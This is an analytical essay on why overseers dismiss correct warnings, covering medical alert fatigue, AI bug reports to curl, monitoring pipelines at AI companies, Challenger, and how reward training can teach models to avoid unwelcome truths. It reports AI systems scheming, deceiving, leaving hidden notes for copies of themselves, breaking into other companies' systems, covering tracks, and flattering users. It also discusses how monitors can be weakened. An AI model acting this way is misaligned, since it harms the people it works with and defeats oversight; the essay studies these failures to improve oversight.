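The 23 studies of ignored medical alerts that Poly and colleagues reviewed differ widely in how many overrides were justified. In one study, intensive care clinicians overrode 93% of alerts about drug doses, and reviewers judged 89% of the overrides appropriate. In another, clinicians overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, and reviewers judged only 29% appropriate. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 10 of every 100 alerts in the first study and 55 of every 100 in the second, although the second had the lower override rate.

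Wrongly dismissing an alert can hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Clinicians most often explained an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These are judgments about a particular patient, which suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, although a fatigued clinician could give the same reasons without thinking.

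Ancker and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive so much information that they can't pick out what matters. In desensitisation, they get used to an alert and respond to it less over time. A hospital could relieve overload by removing uninformative alerts, but this would help less with desensitisation, which might require changing how an alert looks.

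To compare these explanations, Ancker and colleagues examined more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The reminders were for things like vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

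These results support the overload explanation, although the overload seems to come from the number of messages in one visit, not the length of the working day. However, the results are correlations, and a patient with several illnesses both triggers more reminders and leaves the clinician less time for each one.

The figure for repeats is harder to interpret, because a clinician may have good reason to reject the same reminder twice. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Many in the first group may have been standing by their original decision.

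To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders. Desensitisation would have made acceptance peak early and then decline. Only the flu vaccine reminder followed this pattern, and patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

Other studies fit desensitisation better. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that physicians at two American medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. But the alerts may have become less accurate or more numerous over those nine years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that physicians had grown used to them.

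A fall in the override rate can also be misleading. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite as support for overload, pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 of those 930. The pharmacists would have overridden 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. The drop could therefore have happened without any pharmacist paying closer attention.

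A study of interactions with the blood thinner warfarin provides more direct evidence. Experts identified the alerts that clinicians had been wrong to override, and the only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that had appeared at the same time. Most of the other studies measured only how many alerts clinicians overrode, not whether they were wrong to do so.

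Légat and colleagues add that fatigue from one type of alert may make physicians less responsive to other types. An AI company could therefore make a precise monitor less effective by sending its alerts to the same people who handle alerts from a noisy one.

Clinicians ignore some alerts more than others, though. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that physicians in a Seoul emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. None of these medical studies tested whether clinicians wanted an alert to be wrong. They concern correct warnings that people missed or dismissed for other reasons.

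### How AI-written reports flooded curl

Software maintainers now receive many warnings written by AI. The maintainers of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, have described the experience in unusual detail. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use.

The project used to pay between $500 and $10,000 to anyone who reported a genuine vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. In *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), Brockmeier describes a talk in which Stenberg said that about one report in six had once been genuine. AI then made convincing reports almost effortless to produce, and by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 was genuine.

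One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included a fake debugger record of the crash. The function it named as the cause did not exist. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. curl closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

Stenberg also told the same audience that AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. Within weeks of the bounty's closure, the worthless reports had largely stopped. According to his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports in April were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, but 15% to 16% of them now described genuine vulnerabilities.

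The improvement did not reduce the maintainers' work. Suppose for every 100 reports curl used to receive, 5 were genuine. It would now receive 200, about 30 of them genuine, so the maintainers would have to examine and reject 170 instead of 95. Good reports also take longer to assess. Maintainers may be able to reject a fabricated report as soon as they see that the function it names doesn't exist, but each report takes hours to days of work, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

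By mid-September curl had published 45 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of September 18. It published 24 more with its October release, and his email of December 5 lists another 19 due for release on December 9, which would bring the total to 88. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) reports that engineers at one company, Aisle, used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year.

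In October, with about ten reports arriving each day, the maintainers decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described the main maintainers as strained and overloaded. They had discussed dismissing every low-severity vulnerability but decided against it, partly because a reporter can appeal to the international programme that catalogues vulnerabilities, which could then list the flaw without curl's agreement.

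The maintainers also volunteered for a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, they judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The fix proposed in that report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

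The positive predictive value of these reports was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as true, but 91% if any real fault does. Most of the false alarms were real faults mislabeled as vulnerabilities. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might even have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. A maintainer could sensibly learn to discount the label while still taking the fault seriously.

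### Do other projects accept AI reports?

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, used language models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share that showed signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share they confirmed as valid rose by about five percentage points per quarter.

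Maintainers still had reason to be cautious. They rejected 24% of the AI-generated reproducers they evaluated, compared with 5% of other reproducers. A reproducer is code or a set of steps meant to trigger the bug, so a maintainer can often test it by running it.

Maintainers took more actions, such as testing a bug or reviewing a fix, when AI had helped describe a bug that a person had found. They took fewer when AI had found the bug itself, by an average of 0.93 actions per report. This could be a cry-wolf effect, in which maintainers pay less attention to a source that has often been wrong. But AI also tends to find bugs that no user has run into, and it makes sense to spend less time on those.

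Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, taking care to make them reproducible and verify the AI's claims. Maintainers confirmed 37, or 70%, compared with 26% in the main dataset. They rejected only two, and the other 14 had no definite verdict when the researchers wrote their paper. If those 14 bugs are real and nobody ever deals with them, maintainers will have wrongly dismissed more reports by not acting on them than by explicitly rejecting them.

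The cost of checking helps explain why reports go unanswered. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. HackerOne and Google have suspended some of their channels for vulnerability reports, according to Liu and colleagues. Closing a channel blocks true reports as well as false ones, regardless of their content.

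### Alerts inside AI companies

AI companies have published less about the alerts from their own monitors. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, but these figures don't show how many of the flags are true. If even 1% were true, there would be 1,000 real problems a week, and people could read at most one in twenty of them. Anthropic therefore depends on its AI filters to choose the right 50, or to combine related incidents into summaries.

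OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. The first uses activation probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

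Layers of screening can greatly raise the positive predictive value, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second filter checks the original monitor's 2,088 alerts, also with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, it will pass on 81 true alerts and about 40 false ones, so 67% of the alerts reviewers see will be true. If it instead repeats half of the monitor's false alarms, it will pass on 999 false alerts, and only 7.5% of the alerts reviewers see will be true.

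In both cases, the second filter discards 9 true alerts that the first caught. A company that reported only its reviewers' false-rejection rate would leave out these 9 alerts.

### Can past false alarms become an excuse?

Fatigue makes people respond less to every alert, while dislike affects only their response to alerts they don't want to be true. A history of false alarms might connect the two by giving people a respectable reason to dismiss an unwelcome alert. This would fit Kunda's theory that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They can easily build that case by pointing out that the monitor is usually wrong, especially when that is true.

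The three explanations predict different patterns, which the next table illustrates with invented numbers for the share of true alerts a reviewer accepts. A neutral alert might concern another company's model, and an unwelcome one might concern the reviewer's own.

| | Neutral alert, few past false alarms | Unwelcome alert, few past false alarms | Neutral alert, many past false alarms | Unwelcome alert, many past false alarms |
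|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Dislike | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Past false alarms as an excuse | 80% | 75% | 70% | 35% |

If reviewers use past false alarms as an excuse, they should dismiss unwelcome alerts more often than neutral ones, and the gap should widen as the monitor's record gets worse. No experiment seems to have varied both the monitor's record and whether the alert was unwelcome. Such an experiment would also have to measure reviewers' priors, because an unbiased reviewer could produce the same pattern.

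For example, suppose a reviewer investigates whenever the chance of a real problem is at least 30%, and thinks there is a 10% chance of one in another company's model but only a 2% chance in their own. An alert from a reliable monitor, with a likelihood ratio of 45, raises these estimates to 83% and 48%, so the reviewer investigates both models. An alert from a poor monitor, with a likelihood ratio of 5, raises them to only 36% and 9%, so the reviewer investigates the other company's model but not their own, even though they aren't hoping that either model is safe.

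curl is the nearest thing to a real test. Its maintainers had a long record of worthless AI reports to point to, and each new report claimed a fault in their own work and gave them more to do. Some people urged them to use the excuse. Stenberg's answer, in *ignore the slop* (2026), was that "we cannot in good faith pretend they don't exist". He added that reports were now typically accurate, although many users still believed that they were mostly made up. Those users were judging AI reports by a record that had been out of date for months.

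The maintainers' record supports Stenberg, since they confirmed far more vulnerabilities in 2026 than they had expected. But they had strong reasons to be honest. Some of them sell support for curl to customers who expect it to be secure, AI reports often come with a reproducer that can show whether the bug is real, and ignored reporters can appeal. An AI company's managers may face none of these pressures when they read an internal alert about their own model.

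Overload made curl's maintainers stricter. Stenberg wrote in October that he aimed to decline more vulnerability reports on the grounds that the flaws did not hurt any users. When Anthropic's scanner sent another 25 low-severity findings in early December, the maintainers postponed all of them until after the release. Fatigue and lack of time explain the delay at least as well as dislike does, because the maintainers postponed the whole batch without sorting out which findings were unwelcome. They were also fixing faults that they refused to call vulnerabilities, and by November 18 they had dealt with 30 of the 41 real faults in the first batch.

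## How do institutions treat findings that threaten them?

A reviewer who accepts an AI system's warning usually can't act on it alone. The reviewer has to tell a manager, who may have to tell another manager, and each of them may have more to lose than the reviewer. Most research on how institutions handle warnings is about warnings from people, so it applies to AI outputs only by analogy.

### Why bad news travels badly

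People are reluctant to pass on bad news, even when it has nothing to do with them. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, short for "mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, students learned that another participant should phone home about either very good or very bad news. When that person arrived, students were more likely to reveal which kind it was if the news was good.

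If an employee keeps quiet about a red team's finding, the managers haven't made a false rejection, because they never saw it. Silence can therefore make an institution look better than it is. Managers who frighten their staff, for example, will have fewer unwelcome reports to reject.

Employees have some reason to keep quiet about unwelcome findings. John, Blunden and Liu's *Shooting the Messenger* (2019) reports 11 experiments on how people regard someone who brings them bad news. In one, participants rated the person who told them the result of a random draw. They liked that person less if they had lost, although the messenger had no influence on the draw. They did not show the same dislike for a bystander, and the effect was distinct from disliking someone for disagreeing with them. It was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and weaker when people knew that the messenger meant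 well.

This evidence concerns unwelcome news rather than disagreement, but the participants rejected only the messenger, since they could hardly deny that they had lost. A manager can more easily deny the findings of a red-team report. If disliking the team leads the manager to think it careless, the report will seem weaker too.

Managers can also get used to a fault. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. The damage recurred on later flights, but the shuttles returned safely, and NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that they did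 not knowingly break safety rules. They compared each case of damage with previous ones instead of with the original design.

Safe flights are some evidence of safety, but less than they may seem. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of all 24 returning safely would still have been 38%. Even with a 12% risk per flight, it would have been about one in twenty.

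### Having to prove that a launch is dangerous

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they thought cold O-rings might not seal the joints. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest launch so far. According to the report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, NASA managers challenged the engineers' data and conclusion. Thiokol then asked for a break to talk privately, and a senior manager there told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

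Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Commission that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this reversed the usual practice, in which engineers had to show that a flight was safe. Lund testified that they had looked for a way to prove the motor would fail and hadn't found one.

The change in what the engineers had to prove can explain the decision even if nobody misread the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone at the meeting put the chance of disaster at 20%. They would have to cancel if a launch was allowed only when the risk was below 1%, but they would have to go ahead if a launch could be cancelled only when disaster was at least 90% likely. Managers who want to launch can therefore get their way by demanding a standard of proof that the engineers can't meet, without arguing that the engineers are wrong.

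The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It could draw this conclusion about motive because it had the power to question the people involved and examine their documents. Vaughan later studied the same record and put less weight on deliberate trade-offs between safety and schedule than on habits that had built up over years. The Commission also found that the officials with final authority over the launch had not known that Thiokol at first opposed it, so they never had the chance to reject the warning.

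### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

No AI company has undergone an inquiry like that, so outsiders depend mostly on the companies' own accounts, news reports and lawsuits.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on these impressions alone, because the update had done well on automated tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

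None of the testers had explicitly reported the fault, sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, of which the testers' unease was one.

But the user trial was poor evidence against it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it used the same kind of rating to judge trials. A model trained to win users' approval would probably do well in such a trial whether or not it was sycophantic. The testers' impressions were vague, but the testers were at least looking for something other than approval.

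OpenAI had a commercial reason to want an update that users liked, but nothing in its account shows that this led it to discount the testers. It may have trusted numbers more than impressions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, including five children and a teacher at a school. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police to the attacker's ChatGPT account, which OpenAI had banned eight months before the attack.

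O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. A company statement quoted in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* describes the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

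Accounts differ on who decided against a referral. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered one and concluded that the conversations didn't warrant it (CP24, 2026). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia's government goes further, alleging in a lawsuit filed in September 2026 that the review team recommended a referral and management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegation.

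In all of these versions of events, OpenAI accepted the automated flag, since it banned the user. If the province is right, managers rejected a recommendation from their own reviewers. The later attack doesn't show that the recommendation was correct under the policy at the time, because someone who kills eight months later may not have been planning it "imminently" in June. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today, because it has relaxed its criteria to cover users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This suggests that the old threshold was too demanding, but it doesn't show whether anyone misapplied it.

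Motive can't be shown here either. OpenAI cited its threshold, which it defends as protecting the privacy of the many people who use ChatGPT responsibly. A company might also worry about becoming known for reporting its customers. To tell these reasons apart, an investigator would need the conversations and the employees' messages about them. Weichel reports that the conversations have never become public and that OpenAI refused the province's request for them.

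In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's later technical report on the incident. On June 27, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents gain access to the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

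This is the clearest false rejection of the three, because the tool's alert was correct and the people responsible for acting on it let the test continue. It also looks like normalization of deviance, because OpenAI staff had already seen agents break the rules without serious consequences. But the decision alone isn't evidence that the staff on call found the alert unwelcome. They may have had other reasons, such as a run of false alarms or a mistaken belief that the agents could do no harm.

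### Warnings that companies acted on

After the breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers or actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company cited the breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

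The pause shows that a company can act on a finding that is expensive to accept, but OpenAI was not entirely free to ignore this one. The breach was public, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already called for halting development of a Critical-level model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how the company treats a private warning that no rule covers.

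OpenAI also changed what its staff have to prove. If its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the training run immediately (Fortune, 2026). This reverses the standard applied at the Challenger meeting, where uncertainty had allowed work to continue.

A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, instead attributed the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access, and dated it from September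 20 to October 1. By those dates, the pause would have begun several days before the disclosure. So it can be hard to tell why an institution acted on a warning or ignored it.

Around the time the second pause ended, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information but did not disclose details. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said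 the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI responded that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that their violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

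Without the details, outsiders can't determine whether this was a case of punishing the messenger. The fired employees had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, lists METR among four outside groups chosen to evaluate its models and safeguards. The firings could still discourage warnings. In a joint letter, the three wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up. If so, employees may withhold warnings even if they have misunderstood the firings, because the MUM effect depends on what people expect to happen to them.

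In 2025, Anthropic received unwelcome advice from Apollo Research, an outside group it had asked to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published with the finished model, quotes Apollo's finding that the early version schemed and deceived so often in situations where deception was useful that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". The early version had tried to write self-propagating programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

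Anthropic accepted much of the finding but disputed how to interpret it. It attributed most of the behaviour to the early version's known fault of following harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation. It also objected that many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, and that none gave it the instructions an ordinary helpful assistant would get. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025, judging that it had fixed most of the problem, though perhaps not all.

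Kunda's theory would lead us to expect objections like these from a company that disliked a finding, but the objections may also have been right. Anthropic published Apollo's advice where its customers could read it, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to hide the advice. However, the advice was easier to follow than it sounds. Developers routinely keep training early versions, so Anthropic did not have to give up a finished product. The harder decision was whether the final model was safe enough, and Anthropic based that decision on its own tests.

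### Why these cases can't show how often it happens

We can't calculate a reliable false-rejection rate by comparing the known cases in which companies dismissed a correct warning with those in which they acted on one, because the public hears about only some of the warnings. The next table shows the problem with invented numbers for a company that receives 100 costly warnings, 30 of them correct.

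| | All warnings | Warnings the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, company acted | 24 | 1 |
| Correct, company dismissed it | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong, company acted | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong, company dismissed it | 60 | 0 |

The company rejects 6 of the 30 correct warnings, or 20%. But the public hears of only four, three of which the company rejected (75%), because disasters attract more attention than prevented ones. The public could also underestimate the rate. If the company announced six warnings it had accepted and only one it had rejected, the public would see a rejection rate of 14%.

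It also matters how often testers' warnings turn out to be wrong. If testers feel that a model is slightly off before most launches, and nearly all those launches go well, it may be reasonable to go ahead despite their unease. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in the year before it wrote its account. To judge its decision, we would need to know what testers had said about the other updates.

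The Challenger meeting went wrong partly because of a similar omission. Managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage. Damage had occurred on both warm and cold days, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that O-rings had been damaged on every launch below 61°F (16°C), but on only four of 21 warmer launches.

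Knowing the outcome also makes an earlier warning seem clearer than it was. Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them the outcome. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and varied only whether the patient did well. People thought worse of the decision when the patient did badly, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases.

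Readers of the OpenAI cases already know that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic, that the ChatGPT user became a killer and that the agents broke into another company. To reduce hindsight bias, an investigator could mix the original evidence with similar cases that ended harmlessly, remove the outcomes, and ask qualified people what they would have done. This would require records that only the companies have.

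### Do safety researchers accept weak evidence of danger?

People who expect AI to be dangerous may make the opposite mistake and accept false warnings. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this argument about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

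The researchers who tried to teach apes language had much to gain from success, and some raised the animals like their own children. They collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. They also had no clear theory of what would count as language.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including its reliance on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a test designed to block computer programs. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

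Another weakness is the lack of proper comparisons. In a study of models hiding their abilities, researchers told the models to give wrong answers and the models did, which could simply show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a menacing story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. Researchers may say that a model resists being switched off if it has conflicting instructions about whether to shut down and sometimes keeps running, but nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between two desserts because it had conflicting instructions about which to recommend.

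They also object to the vocabulary. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use does not necessarily "know" when it is itself being tested. Researchers who describe a model as "pretending" assume that it has a stable identity behind the pretence.

These criticisms identify real gaps in the evidence, and Summerfield and colleagues stress that they are not dismissing the possibility of scheming. Their explanation for the gaps has less support. They point out that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who expect very powerful AI soon, and suggest that concern about AI leads them to over-interpret what they see. That is plausible, but Summerfield and colleagues did not measure the researchers' bias, so the evidence for motivated reasoning here is no better than it is for OpenAI's managers. Confirmation bias also seems more likely than motivated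 reasoning. The ape researchers hoped that their animals would talk, whereas someone who fears scheming presumably hopes not to find it, even if finding it would help their reputation.

Anthropic objected that Apollo's tests told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, and Summerfield and colleagues make much the same criticism of such experiments. Anthropic had an interest in doubting the result, but the way to judge its objection is to rerun the tests with ordinary instructions.

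Events since then have weakened part of the critique. In 2025, much of the evidence came from fictional scenarios that researchers had designed to tempt a model. In the summer of 2026, according to NPR, OpenAI's agents hacked into real companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. Whether to call this scheming remains an open question. According to Axios, OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests it had set them, and that its training had sometimes rewarded them for using unintended methods. An overseer could doubt that the agents were scheming and still have good reason to stop them.

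Ape language research declined after one of its own enthusiasts checked it. Herbert Terrace had hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. He recorded Nim's sessions with trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive, 16-sign plea for an orange. Terrace published the result, and funding for the research collapsed.

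## What does a model learn from overseers who reject unwelcome truths?

Developers use overseers' verdicts both to decide whether to act on an output and to train models, so rejecting a correct output can change what a model says in future.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes pairs of answers and human raters choose the answer they prefer from each pair. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices and give any answer a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

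The training algorithm receives the score but not the reason for it. If raters reject a true answer because they dislike it, the algorithm makes the model less likely to give that answer, just as it would if they had rejected it for being false.

Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and a developer asks a model whether it does. Overseers reject the true but unwelcome answer 40% of the time and the false but welcome one 25% of the time. If an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the true answer averages 0.60 and the false one 0.75, so the model gets more reward on average by calling the product sound.

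The 40% false-rejection rate isn't enough to teach a model to give false answers. A true answer gets an average reward of 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false-rejection rate, and a false answer gets *a*, the share of wrong answers that overseers accept. The false answer gets a higher reward only if *f* + *a* is more than 1. If the same overseers accepted just 30% of false answers, true answers would still get twice the reward. Overseers who reject many answers, both true and false, can still train a truthful model, though more slowly.

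Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Developers often penalise a model for drifting away from its original behaviour, and with the usual form of penalty the best-scoring model satisfies

odds of the true answer after training = odds before × *e*^((reward for truth − reward for falsehood)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model gave the true answer 90% of the time before training, it would end up giving it 67% of the time when β is 0.1, and 31% of the time when β is 0.05.

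Most questions have no unwelcome answer, but this protects a model's honesty only if the model can't tell which questions have one. The next table assumes that one question in ten has an unwelcome true answer, and that overseers accept 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones on the other questions.

| What the model does | Reward on neutral questions | Reward on unwelcome questions | Average reward |
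|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.870 |
| Always gives a false answer | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.255 |
| Tells the truth unless it is unwelcome | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.885 |

The third model earns the most. A developer who tracked only the average would see approval rise slightly as the model became less honest.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Research on sycophancy provides the most direct evidence about real raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

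To look for the cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The measure of agreement combined users' "beliefs, biases, and preferences", so it can't separate disagreeing with a conclusion from disliking it.

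In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote responses to 266 misconceptions and scored them with the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive response that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because the bare corrections gave no details. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the response that agreed with the user, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

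Human raters also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters weren't the people who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Their errors show that people can miss a correct answer when a false one is well written, but not that anyone disliked the truth.

Training on such scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

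Two papers from November 2026 also suggest that raters are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three human preference datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so raters weren't rewarding flattery in those cases.

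*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that developers use in an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. The researchers identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training examples matched it. Both kinds of data matched it more strongly than the average training example did, but the match was stronger in the preference data for only one model, OLMo 3. This measures how strongly the model's internal activity registers sycophancy in the examples, which may differ from how much sycophancy the model learns from them.

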